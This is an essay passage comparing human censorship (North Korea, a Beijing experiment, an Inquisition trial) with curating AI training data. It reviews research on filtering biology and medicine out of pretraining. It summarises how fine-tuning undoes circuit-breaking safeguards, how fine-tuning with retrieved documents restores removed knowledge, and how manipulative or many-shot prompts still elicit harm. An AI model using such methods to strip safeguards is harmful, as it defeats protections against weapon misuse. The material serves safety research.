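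The pressure has continued this year. Civicus Monitor's *North Korea* (2026) reports the public execution in May of two university students who had run a secret video club. It also reports searches of laptops and phones at universities after seven students in Pyongyang built software to get round the state's controls. These accounts come from Daily NK, which relies on unnamed sources inside the country, so outsiders can seldom check them. The 2023 survey is consistent with this pressure. People still in the country reported watching much less often than those who had left before the 2020 law, though they may just have been more cautious on the phone.

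Pandemic border closures made smuggling harder, which left radio as the easiest way to get outside information into North Korea. But in 2025 the American government dismantled the agency behind Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, and in July four stations that analysts link to South Korea's intelligence service went off the air. 38 North added up the hours across all stations and frequencies and found that foreign broadcasting to North Korea had dropped from 415 hours a day to 89. By October the drop had reached 85 percent, and television broadcasts had ended.

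The number of frequencies matters as much as the hours. At 11 p.m., a popular time to listen, stations had used 25 frequencies at once, and on most nights the jammers left several of them clear. After the cuts, only six remained. A government able to jam 20 frequencies would have missed five before the cuts, but can now jam all six.

Some broadcasts have since returned. A radio enthusiast recorded a strong Korean-language signal from Voice of America in April 2026 (Greenall, 2026, *VOA Hitting the Target in Korea*). Radio Free Asia (2026) now pays for its own limited shortwave broadcasts because it still has no access to the American government's transmitters. But that same spring the campaigner Suzanne Scholte told a commission of the US Congress that South Korea had, for the first time, ended all its radio broadcasting to the North. The North Korean government's control over what its people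 hear therefore depends partly on decisions in Washington and Seoul, which greatly increased that control in 2025.

### Free access for students in Beijing

North Koreans risk prison to watch soap operas. In Beijing in 2015, a student could reach any foreign website with a tool that cost at most 25 dollars a month, and no law explicitly regulated such tools. Yet only about 3 percent of Chinese internet users regularly bought one. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested whether price and inconvenience were the reason so few did.

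They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, most of them from one of the best and most liberal in the country. They set aside 331 who already used a tool to bypass censorship and assigned the other 1,476 at random to four groups:

| | No encouragement | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary censored internet | 185 students | 328 students |
| Free uncensored access | 313 students | 650 students |

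The students had free access for 18 months through one of the fastest tools on the market, which took less than a minute to set up. The encouragement lasted only the first four months. For two months the students received newsletters that introduced blocked news sites and pointed out that these sites often report sensitive events differently. Over the next two months they could take four short quizzes, each paying $2.50 for a right answer, and could find the answers on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*. With the students' agreement, the tool's server logged which foreign sites they visited, so Chen and Yang did not have to rely on the students' own accounts of their reading.

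Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55 percent of the students who received the free tool without encouragement activated it, while 86 percent of those who won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Active users of the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, much of it on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. They spent practically no time on foreign news sites, which fewer than 5 percent visited regularly, and this did not increase over the months. They may have picked up some news on Facebook or Twitter, where the server could not record what they read, but their total time on foreign sites did not rise when sensitive stories broke.

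The quizzes led the encouraged students to read more, but the newsletters made no difference. Students who had switched on the tool began to spend 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times*, and they kept reading after the payments ended. Over the following year, the encouragement added an average of 3.4 minutes a week across the whole group, counting those who never switched on the tool as zero. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent only about 13 minutes a week on the site. The students also read more when there was more to learn. Their reading was 157 percent above its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore wealth that the Chinese media did not cover.

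When the free access ended, 23 percent of the encouraged students paid to renew it. In total, 52 percent were likely to keep their access, including those who planned to buy another tool.

### How much the students' beliefs changed

By the final survey, in April 2017, the students given both access and encouragement differed from the others in what they knew and thought.

| Outcome | Effect of access with encouragement |
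|---|---|
| Correct answers to seven questions on censored recent events | 0.9 more |
| Having heard of protests in Greater China in the past decade | 42.4% more likely |
| Forecast of China's economic growth in 2017 | 0.9 percentage points lower, at 5.92% |
| Trust in the central government, from 0 to 10 | 1.58 lower |
| Satisfaction with the government's economic performance, from 0 to 10 | 1.25 lower |
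| Satisfaction with its political performance, from 0 to 10 | 1.31 lower |
| Plans to apply to a graduate school abroad | 13.5 percentage points higher, from 21.1% |
| Taking part in protests or local voting | No detectable change |

They knew no more than the others about events that the domestic media covered, so the difference came from the censored material. Students who received the encouragement but no access were almost identical to those who received neither, so hints from the researchers are unlikely to explain the difference.

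Chen and Yang also calculated a median persuasion rate of 45 percent, compared with 8 percent for the Chinese politics textbooks. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the higher one applies to students who actively used the tool. On all the outcomes combined, the median student with access and encouragement rose only from the 47th to the 55th percentile. Students who had been more favourable to the government changed more than its critics did, perhaps because they had further to move. This is some evidence against the idea that people accept only what fits their existing beliefs.

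Uncensored news changed the students' beliefs but did not necessarily make them more accurate. The researchers paid students for good forecasts of where the Shanghai stock index would end the year. Those with access and encouragement predicted 3,046 on average, and the others about 3,364. The index closed at 3,307, so the first group was further off. One year of one stock market proves little, but there is another reason for doubt, which is that the *New York Times* also selects what it prints. The students had added a second source, which the Chinese government did not control, and their views of China moved towards that source's.

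The students reported their own attitudes, and about a quarter of the original participants did not complete the final survey. Neither problem looks serious. The dropout rate did not differ detectably between the groups. Chen and Yang also checked for self-censorship at the start, using an indirect method that hid individual answers. They estimated that 69.7 percent of students distrusted the central government, compared with 68.9 percent who said so when asked directly.

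### Why they had not looked before

Fear does not explain the students' lack of interest well. A payment of 2.50 dollars is unlikely to persuade anyone to defy a government they fear, and most of the students who used the tool were willing to visit pornographic sites while the server logged their browsing. Ignorance that foreign news existed does not explain it either, because the newsletters made them aware of it and had no effect.

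Chen and Yang think that the students underestimated what foreign news would add to what they already read. They model this as a gambler's choice about whether to try a slot machine with an unknown payoff. In simplified form, a student expects a foreign site to be worth v and the time and effort of visiting it to be c. If v is less than c, the student stays away and never finds out whether v was too low. A temporary reward r changes the decision if v + r is greater than c. Once the student has read the site for a while, v moves towards the site's true value, and if that is greater than c, the student keeps reading after the reward stops. The students' answers fit this account. Those who had read foreign news came to trust it more and domestic news less, and would pay 34 percent more for uncensored access than before.

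Chen and Yang acknowledge that habit could explain part of the lasting increase, and the experiment was not designed to separate habit from other causes. It also excluded the 331 students who had already bought access, the group with the most obvious interest in uncensored information. The finding that free access has no effect therefore applies only to the other four-fifths, who could have bought it cheaply but had not.

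Censorship can create demand when it takes away something people already value. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts, who found that after China suddenly blocked Instagram in 2014, many users got tools to reach it again and then visited other blocked websites for the first time. A student who has never read the *New York Times* does not miss it the way these users missed Instagram.

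### What roommates learned

A handful of readers could defeat the censors if they told everyone else what they learned. The students lived in dormitory rooms of four, so Chen and Yang could measure how much news spread between roommates. When a student actively browsed foreign news sites and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a model covering 11 events, an informed student passed the news on to a roommate without access 11.8 percent of the time. News of the Panama Papers spread more than most. Among students without access or encouragement, 56 percent knew about them if no roommate had received both access and encouragement, and 78 percent if one had.

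The average is low partly because uninformed students "do not know what and when to ask". Informed students have to raise the subject themselves, which may feel politically risky, and they tend to assume that their friends have already heard. About three-quarters of the students who bought their own tools had a roommate who also used one, compared with about a quarter of other students. So much of what they passed on went to people who could have read it themselves.

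Chen and Yang then simulated what would happen if every student had free access. The share who knew about the Panama Papers would rise by 3 percentage points. Adding the four months of encouragement would raise it by another 30, to 98 percent, and it would stay above 90 percent even after students had to pay for access. The simulation assumes that the government would not respond, but it probably would if a whole generation of students started reading banned newspapers. The experiment covered 15 percent of the undergraduates at one university and far fewer at the other.

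### Having a source and using it

North Korea supports the claim that people always have some source their rulers did not choose. Its government, though very determined, could not stop rumours or control everything that crossed the border. When food ran out, hunger gave people a reason to look elsewhere, which the government had not planned. It is uncertain how many North Koreans now have access to more than this, or how often.

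The Beijing experiment weakens the argument that curating training data gives more control than any human canon. The argument relies on people having outside sources, but a source helps them resist a curator only if they use it. The 313 students who received the free tool and no encouragement had access to outside news for 18 months and made almost no use of it. Human censorship can therefore work much better than one would expect from the number of leaks, so the advantage of curating a corpus is smaller than claimed.

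A language model that can search the web may resemble those students. It writes its own search queries, and its training helps determine the words it chooses. If a developer removed every mention of a famine from the corpus, the model could still find the famine when a user named it or when a page opened for another reason mentioned it, but it would otherwise have little reason to search for it. This is a conjecture based on an experiment on people. Researchers could test it by training two models on corpora that differ only in whether they mention an event, giving both a search tool, asking them about the surrounding decade, and counting how often each one finds the event.

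The comparison may be too pessimistic about models in one respect, because a developer can instruct a model to search widely before every answer, while Chen and Yang had to pay students to look. It may be too optimistic in another, because a student who had read about the Panama Papers could remember them in the next conversation. A model whose training data left out the famine will still lack that information when the next user arrives, unless the software saves what the model found.

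## A miller before the Inquisition: what human readers bring to the books they are given

Domenico Scandella, a miller in sixteenth-century Italy, had read only a few books, but he drew from them an account of creation that neither the writers nor the Church intended. The Inquisition, the Church's court for heresy, tried him twice. The historian Carlo Ginzburg reconstructed his ideas from the trial records in *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976). His case helps to show what people bring to a book that its curator did not give them, and whether a language model has anything similar.

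### What Menocchio read

Scandella, whom everyone called Menocchio, was born in 1532 in Montereale, a village about 100 kilometres north of Venice. When the Inquisition arrested him in 1583, he had been telling people his opinions for decades. *Ginzburg's Menocchio* (2001), a critical essay by Levine and Vahed on Ginzburg's book, cites Andrea Del Col, who edited the trial records. Del Col found that the region's courts did little about heretics before about 1580 and that people seldom reported them. So for most of Menocchio's adult life, hardly anyone was trying to control what he said.

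The miller renounced his beliefs in May 1584 and spent another 20 months in prison. The court then let him go home, on condition that he stay in the village and wear a garment marked with flaming crosses. He often left it off because wearing it lost him work, and he kept talking about his beliefs. In 1599 the Inquisition convicted him again, and the Venetian authorities almost certainly burnt him at the stake.

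One of the miller's books was the *Fioretto della Bibbia*, a popular collection of Bible stories that he bought in Venice. He also read a book about the Virgin Mary, a poem about the Last Judgement, and the *Travels* of John Mandeville, a medieval description of distant lands and their religions.

Some of Menocchio's reading broke the rules. The Church's 1564 index of prohibited books allowed a Bible in Italian only to readers with written permission. It also banned Boccaccio's *Decameron* until the offending passages were removed, and Menocchio read it uncut. A witness at the second trial thought he had owned a Koran. But Ginzburg considered most of the titles fairly obvious ones that could not explain where Menocchio got what a fellow villager called his "fantastic opinions".

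Menocchio told the court that the world began in chaos, with earth, air, water and fire mixed together. A mass formed out of them "just as cheese is made out of milk" (quoted in LibraryThing's *The Cheese and the Worms*), and the worms that appeared in it were the angels. He also rejected the Trinity, called baptism an invention, and held that God would save Christians, heretics, Turks and Jews alike.

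Menocchio's conclusions went well beyond his books. In the poem about the Last Judgement, Christ rebukes people who did not feed him when he was hungry. Menocchio concluded that loving one's neighbour was a greater rule than loving God. Mandeville reported that different nations held different beliefs. According to the reading notes *Ginzburg 1980*, this led Menocchio to believe that the soul dies with the body.

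### Ginzburg's explanation and the objections to it

Ginzburg argued that an oral peasant culture stood like a screen between Menocchio and the page. In an example from History Today's *‘The Cheese and the Worms’ by Carlo Ginzburg review*, Menocchio read the poem as a lesson about neighbours because his culture valued neighbourliness above religious observance. Ginzburg thought this culture preserved a very old rural religion, "intolerant of dogma and ritual" and at bottom pre-Christian, as The MIT Press Reader's *‘The Cheese and the Worms’* quotes him. He pointed to similar ideas held by another miller, Pighino, and expressed in a poem by an unknown countryman near Lucca.

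Ginzburg also admitted that the link to a remote oral tradition was unproven and might stay that way. An oral tradition leaves few traces, so the theory is hard to support or refute. Levine and Vahed object that Ginzburg never says what the tradition contained. They cite the historian Dominick LaCapra, who thought Menocchio's special regard for books fitted badly with a theory that puts oral culture first. They also doubt that Menocchio was a typical peasant. He had been mayor, parish administrator and tithe collector, he worked as a carpenter and played music at feasts, and he may have gone to Venice three times in 1583 alone.

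Other historians have looked elsewhere for the source of Menocchio's ideas. Del Col saw similarities to the Cathars, a medieval heretical movement, but could not find the people who would have passed their ideas on. Paola Zambelli suggested that friars and physicians had brought home what they heard from professors at Padua. Menocchio may have encountered such ideas through a childhood friend, a priest whom the Inquisition had also tried.

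Levine and Vahed favour the Koran. A Venetian publisher had issued an Italian translation in 1547. A man called Simon, who had spent a night talking with Menocchio, told a priest that a "most beautiful book" the miller had described must be the Koran. Levine and Vahed also match Menocchio's statements with verses that deny the Trinity or treat Jesus as a human prophet. But several of their other parallels, such as Joseph explaining the dream of the thin cows, are also in the Bible, so those parallels don't establish which book he was using. The testimony is also second-hand, and Levine and Vahed acknowledge that their case is as conjectural as Ginzburg's.

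The trial records also limit what any theory can establish. They contain a frightened man's answers to questions designed to find heresy, and a scribe wrote them down in a different language from the one the miller spoke. His neighbours shared the local oral culture, whatever it was, and still found his ideas strange, so it cannot fully explain them.

Which of these historians is right matters less for the question of control, because village traditions, a friend's university learning and a foreign scripture would all be outside sources. Mandeville's *Travels* raises a separate problem for a censor, because a travel book that only describes other religions can lead a reader to doubt his own. This weakens the argument's first premise, that resistance always needs something the curator did not choose, and the same problem could affect a training corpus as well as a library.

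### What no censor supplied

Menocchio explained heaven and earth by things he knew from work and daily life. He said God made the world with the angels' help, as a master carpenter builds a house faster with helpers. The Inquisition could confiscate his books, but he would still know about cheese and carpentry. That knowledge gave him comparisons but no evidence about the creation, which nobody can observe. Experience is a stronger defence against false claims about a reader's own life. A hungry villager who reads that the harvest was excellent has reason to doubt it.

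Other people argued with Menocchio, listened to him and probably gave him ideas. They also protected him. The village priest had known him for thirty or forty years and had often heard his heresies, but may have denounced him only because an official said it was a priest's duty. Menocchio could therefore try out an argument on many people, over years, before any authority tried to stop him.

According to one witness, he also argued about the faith just for the sake of arguing, which the Church did not teach him to do. Whether people are born with tendencies that help them resist a curated upbringing is a question for psychology. Researchers have closely studied two possible tendencies, a habit of checking what others say and an early preference for kindness.

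### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people have "epistemic vigilance", a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. Their argument is evolutionary. Speakers often gain by misleading listeners, and listeners who believed everything could lose more from communication than they gained. Since people still rely on one another's words, they must be able to adjust their trust well enough to make listening worthwhile. The paper compares this to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone is watching a little.

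A listener can be vigilant about the speaker, by considering whether the person knows the subject and has a motive to deceive. The listener can also be vigilant about the claim, by comparing it with whatever beliefs come to mind while understanding it. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Becoming a doctor takes many years, so you have to give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your trust in Lucy. You will probably give up whichever you hold less firmly.

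Children start checking what they are told at an early age. In studies that Sperber and colleagues review, infants of 16 months notice when someone uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and two-year-olds often correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. In one experiment, most of them trusted what they saw over several people who all gave the same wrong answer.

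Some psychologists think people believe first and check later. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". When the experimenters distracted them while they were processing that word, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. In a later experiment with statements that mattered more if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

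Mercier, one of the team, applied the idea to politics and propaganda in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that mass persuasion is difficult because people are on guard against harmful beliefs but still open to good evidence. The Chinese textbook reform only partly fits this argument, since the new books won over about a quarter of the students who had preferred free markets.

The main criticism is that people who look out for deception don't necessarily detect it. Michaelian, in *The evolution of testimony* (2013), accepts that people watch for lies but cites extensive research in which they rarely catch them, because liars give few and weak signs. He concludes that people can usually believe what they hear mainly because most speakers are honest. Shieber (2023), in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, adds that people also judge competence poorly, and suggests that they pay more attention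 to a speaker's social status than to truth. The philosophical paper *Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* argues that people are remarkably gullible but can still reject claims that are implausible or come from a doubtful source.

Sperber and colleagues agree that lies are hard to detect from a speaker's behaviour. This matters little to someone reading a catechism, who cannot observe the author but can still compare the text with their other beliefs. Michaelian accepts that this comparison can filter out some falsehoods, but he thinks it takes too much effort to happen often.

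If Michaelian is right, people are less protected against a determined curator than Sperber and colleagues suggest. Listeners would be relying on the honesty of the people around them, and a government that decides who may speak can silence honest people. Even comparing a claim with their other beliefs helps listeners only if the curator did not supply those beliefs too.

### Whether babies prefer helpers

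In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported evidence that babies judge others' behaviour before they can talk. They showed infants a wooden character with eyes, which tried and failed to climb a hill. A second character pushed it up, and a third pushed it down. When the experimenters offered the infants the helper and the hinderer, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If such a preference is inborn, even a perfectly controlled education would start with a child who already favoured some kinds of behaviour over others.

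A much larger study did not find the effect. In *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2024), Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories. They tested 1,018 infants, of whom 567 met the conditions for inclusion. Among the included infants who saw the social version, 49.3 percent chose the helper, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

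The replication does not rule out every early moral preference, because it tested only one scene and one response, reaching for a toy. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) used a different scene, with a ball, and found that infants looked longer at the helper, though they did not reliably evaluate characters who behaved inconsistently. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026) reviews ten years of such joint projects and reports that some infant findings replicate well and others do not, and that the methods have limits that larger samples cannot fix.

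Even a solid result at eleven months would not show that the preference was inborn, because by then a baby has had nearly a year of other people's help. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which infants with a brother or sister had stronger expectations of fair sharing than those without. The evidence for an inborn moral sense is therefore too weak for the comparison between people and models to rely on it much.

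Dispositions that aren't moral can also hinder a curator. Children dislike hunger without learning to from a book, and hunger broke North Korea's information blockade.

### What a model has instead

During pretraining, a language model has no counterpart to Menocchio's work or friends. It can learn a lot about cheese, but only from documents. Much of what his neighbours said aloud would now be posted on internet forums, so a model may learn from something like a village's talk if the curator keeps the forums in the training data.

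A model's closest equivalent to an inborn disposition is its training procedure, which makes some statements easier to learn than others, regardless of their content. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) trained the model GPT-3 on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, and then tested whether it could act as those chatbots. Training on 300 identical copies of each description had almost no effect, but with 300 different wordings the model succeeded 17 percent of the time. This tendency would hinder a curator who repeated one slogan, but the curator could overcome it by having another model rephrase the slogan.

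Pretraining indirectly rewards a model for separating reliable sources from unreliable ones, although it does not directly favour the truth. If an encyclopaedia's statements keep turning up in other documents and a gossip site's do not, the model can predict those documents better by using the encyclopaedia's statements.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model would learn this difference. They invented 60 more chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unattributed descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other, and the team varied how often that outlet was TechNews. They then asked the model about the remaining 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

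| How often the unnamed descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's version for the other chatbots |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model came to favour the outlet that the other text supported, even when that outlet was wrong a quarter of the time. But the model only had to recall a description. When Berglund and colleagues tried to test whether it would also act on the more reliable outlet's descriptions, the early results were inconclusive.

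*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found that a source's past reliability also affects how much a model learns from new statements. The researchers gave famous people meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a small model on statements of which alias belonged to whom. Each statement began with one of two tags, which were random strings of letters. Statements with one tag always agreed with a set of questions and answers about the aliases, and statements with the other never did.

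The team then trained the model on statements about new aliases, with the same two tags but no questions and answers. The model answered questions about the new aliases better when the statement had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The tags had no inherent meaning, so the model could have learned which one to rely on only from the first round of training.

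When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. The model may have mostly learned to discount the unreliable source rather than to give extra weight to the reliable one.

Both experiments date from 2023 and used artificial text. The second used a model with 2.8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The effect first appeared at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models, so current models may well show it more strongly. Models therefore have a partial counterpart to the way people judge a source by its track record, which is one part of epistemic vigilance.

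Relying on a track record can also backfire. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues made the usually reliable tag wrong in a small share of cases, the model learned the false statements with that tag better than the true statements with the usually unreliable one, even though questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false statements. People have the same weakness, and a newspaper that is accurate about the weather and football can use its reputation to mislead them about a war. But a reader who was at the battle can tell that the report is false, even if the newspaper is usually accurate.

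A model in pretraining can learn how reliable a source is only from how well it agrees with the rest of the corpus, so whoever controls the rest of the corpus can change which source looks reliable. Suppose an official newspaper and an independent one disagree about 100 events. Letters, court records and other documents support the independent paper on 80 of them and the official paper on 20. A curator leaves both newspapers unchanged but deletes the documents for 75 of those 80 events. Only 25 events then have any outside evidence, and it supports the official paper on 20 of them, so that paper's apparent reliability rises from 20 to 80 percent.

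A model that behaved as GPT-3 did would then give the official version of new events more than nine times out of ten. But the curator would first have to find and remove nearly all the inconvenient documents, including those that mention an event only in passing, and a model may still be able to infer what they said.

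## Removing a subject from a model's training data

Deleting a subject from a corpus can fail because the filter misses some documents, or because the model infers the missing facts from the rest. The best evidence on both problems comes from research on AI safety. Developers worry that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and they cannot control how other people retrain a model once they publish its parameters. Researchers have therefore tried leaving parts of biology and medicine out of the corpus. A government could use the same methods to keep a model from learning about a famine.

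### Models that never read about one branch of biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained a set of models that differed mainly in what had been filtered out of their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The Chinese textbook reform produced comparable groups of students by luck, and even they came from different families and provinces. The researchers could train the same kind of model several times on different data.

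The researchers wanted to remove a body of published science that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. They had another model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on the subject, then used a program to search the training data for those terms. About 92 percent of the documents in the training data contained too few of the terms to need further checking. To review the other 8 percent, the researchers trained a small model, called a classifier, on almost 200,000 labelled examples to tell the unwanted science from ordinary biology and other text.

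For the pretraining corpus, the team used only the keyword search and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the total. For the midtraining data, it tried the keyword search alone, which removed 9.36 percent of documents, and the search combined with the classifier, which removed 4.96 percent. A keyword filter is crude and might delete a news report on food poisoning because it contains "pathogen" and one other listed word. The team accepted such losses because it cared more about removing as much material on the subject as possible.

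Ordinary multiple-choice tests exaggerate what a model knows. On the standard test for this subject, always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 percent, while guessing at random would score 25. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format, in which the model never sees the options together and software checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. In this format the filtered models did no better than chance. Their multiple-choice scores also fell but stayed above chance.

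The team found no loss in other areas when it tested the models on 53 subjects, including law and history, and on common sense and reading comprehension. But it cautions that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss.

This result is some evidence that a filter can miss a small share of documents and still hide a subject. Some relevant text almost certainly got through, since a document could discuss the subject without using two of the listed terms, but these models did not learn enough from it to pass the harder test.

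Human censorship rarely works so well. In the Beijing experiment, more than half of the students with neither free access nor encouragement still knew about the censored Panama Papers. The comparison favours the filter, however, because specialised science comes up in far fewer conversations than a financial scandal. A famine would be harder to filter out, because it would appear in memoirs, novels and family histories, often for only a sentence or two.

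### Filtering words instead of documents

Models can learn a surprising amount from passing mentions. GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives this as one reason to filter tokens rather than whole documents.

Researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove their knowledge of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. A classifier marked every medical token in the corpus. In one version, the model still read the marked tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers also replaced each marked token with a placeholder, so the model couldn't read it. A biography could lose the sentence about its subject's final illness and keep the rest. For the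 same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the models' knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents did.

The largest filtered models scored around chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, with no noticeable loss on biology or other subjects. Rathi and Radford also asked them commonly searched health questions and had another model grade the answers. After token filtering, the answers were ten times less correct and four times less coherent than the unfiltered model's.

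To express the loss of medical knowledge as an amount of computing, the researchers measured how well their largest filtered model predicted medical articles, then estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict them equally well. The unfiltered model would need about one 7,000th of what the filtered model had used. When they removed whole documents instead, the figure was about one 30th.

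Such ratios sound more dramatic than the underlying difference, because a model's predictions improve slowly as computing increases. Suppose that each doubling of computing lowers a model's prediction error on medical text by 5 percent. Since 7,000 is about 12.8 doublings, the filtered model's error would be

1 / 0.95^12.8 ≈ 1.9

times the error of an unfiltered model of the same size. A ratio of 30 is 4.9 doublings, which gives 1.3 times the error.

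The figure of 7,000 is also approximate. If the researchers increased the amount of text in proportion to the number of parameters, as is usual, their largest model used roughly 900 times as much computing as their smallest. They therefore probably had to extend the curve for unfiltered models to sizes smaller than any they trained.

The slowdown grew with the size of the model. Larger filtered models still knew more medicine than smaller ones, but they improved with size more slowly than unfiltered models, so they fell further behind. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in models that predict protein sequences instead of sentences. If the pattern continues in the much larger commercial models, which neither study tested, removing a subject will leave filtered models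 further behind unfiltered ones as models grow.

### How much retraining undoes the removal

Developers have more often tried to suppress a subject after pretraining, when the model has already learned it. Circuit breaking, one of the strongest such methods, scrambles a model's internal processing whenever it handles text on the subject. Researchers have repeatedly undone these safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, after a small batch of text.

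O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on scientific text about the missing subject. The models resisted learning it for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with post-training safeguards.

Another test helps to explain the difference. When the team fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the knowledge came back, but the filtered models showed no more knowledge than before. Circuit breaking had only blocked the knowledge, and further training on almost anything could remove the block, whereas the filtered models had little knowledge to recover.

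A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 21 months to read 300 million tokens, whereas people can learn the basics of a science from a few textbooks. But 300 million tokens is only one part in 1,800 of the models' earlier training data, and O'Brien and colleagues do not consider it a very large amount. They think the main obstacle for someone retraining a model would be finding enough good text on the subject. Maiwald and colleagues agree that retraining takes little compute, and a modest amount of fine-tuning restored almost everything that filtering had removed from their own protein models.

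Glarou and Jaggi (2026, *DETER*) made relearning harder by combining filtering with suppression. At regular intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to predict some of the removed medical documents less well. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, then needed 2.1 million tokens of medical text to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model, compared with about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone.

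Those 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book, are hard to reconcile with the 300 million in O'Brien and colleagues' test. The studies used different subjects, filters and models, but much of the gap may come from what they measured. A model can get better at predicting medical articles just by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas answering a specialist question requires knowing a particular fact. A filtered model may therefore take much longer to learn a subject's facts than its language.

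How long a model stays ignorant of a removed subject also depends on who can change its parameters. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it if they have suitable text on the subject, but a person using a commercial chatbot usually cannot. A pupil who leaves a strict school, by contrast, can read other books without anyone's permission.

Besides deleting information about the subject, O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false information. They had a model rewrite the scientific documents with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and added the results to the midtraining data. This slowed relearning only slightly, less than they had expected. Fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the subject.

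The researchers suspect that the false documents helped the models guess by familiarising them with biological language, and that the errors, invented separately for each document, did not form a consistent account. A curator who wanted a model to report a good harvest in a famine year might therefore have to write a whole false history, with grain prices, letters and speeches that agree with one another.

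### Giving a filtered model the missing facts

A filtered model can still use new information given in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. An expert would know the answers, while other people would find the questions hard without the summary and easy with it. The filtered models answered well when given the summary, because they had learned enough language and general science from the rest of the corpus to use facts they had not been trained on.

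Retrieval can therefore weaken the premise that a language model has almost no outside sources, unless the curator also chooses the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company could let its model search a specialist database only for trusted users. This is a sensible precaution for dangerous science, but a company could restrict political history in the same way.

Circuit breaking prevented models from using retrieved information, so they failed the questions even when they were given the answer. Human censors have no equivalent power, because they cannot stop a reader who has a forbidden page from understanding it. The protection from circuit breaking is easy to lose, though, since fine-tuning on Wikipedia removed it. No model, even with both safeguards, withstood fine-tuning on the subject combined with access to the right document.

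The test shows only that a filtered model can use a document someone gives it, not whether the model would look for one itself. The Beijing students who were given only free access almost never looked.

### Why filtering may not change how a model behaves

Removing a subject limits what a model knows. It is less clear whether it can also change how the model tends to behave, and O'Brien and colleagues doubt that it can reliably. They wanted to explain why their own filtering had made models safer, while two other studies from 2025, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, got weaker results from removing toxic text such as abuse.

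Both teams filtered harmful text out of the training data and then gave the models safety training. They found that certain manipulative prompts sometimes worked better on these models than on models trained on the harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on Maini's models. Those trained on filtered data were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour, and a prompt containing a series of bad examples could still make them behave harmfully.

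Maini, Li and their colleagues concluded that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour in order to avoid it. That explanation does not fit the biology results, where ignorance made the models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it applies only to propensities. Precise scientific knowledge comes from a small subset of documents, and removing them removes the knowledge because a model cannot guess the result of an experiment it has never read about. A propensity such as insulting people does not depend on precise knowledge, since a model can do it with ordinary words and can learn how quarrels go from almost any novel.

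Rathi and Radford's results support part of this distinction. Their token-filtered models learned to decline medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, even though a model without medical knowledge might not recognise such questions. Removing knowledge of medicine did not make the models harder to train in how to behave, whereas removing toxic text had.

The distinction is still a conjecture, which O'Brien and colleagues formed after comparing experiments that used different models and tests. Filtering can also affect behaviour. Rathi and Radford cite earlier work in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text produced less of it, although they were harder to train to respond well to toxic requests. Researchers have also tried to shape models' behaviour by filtering text about AI.

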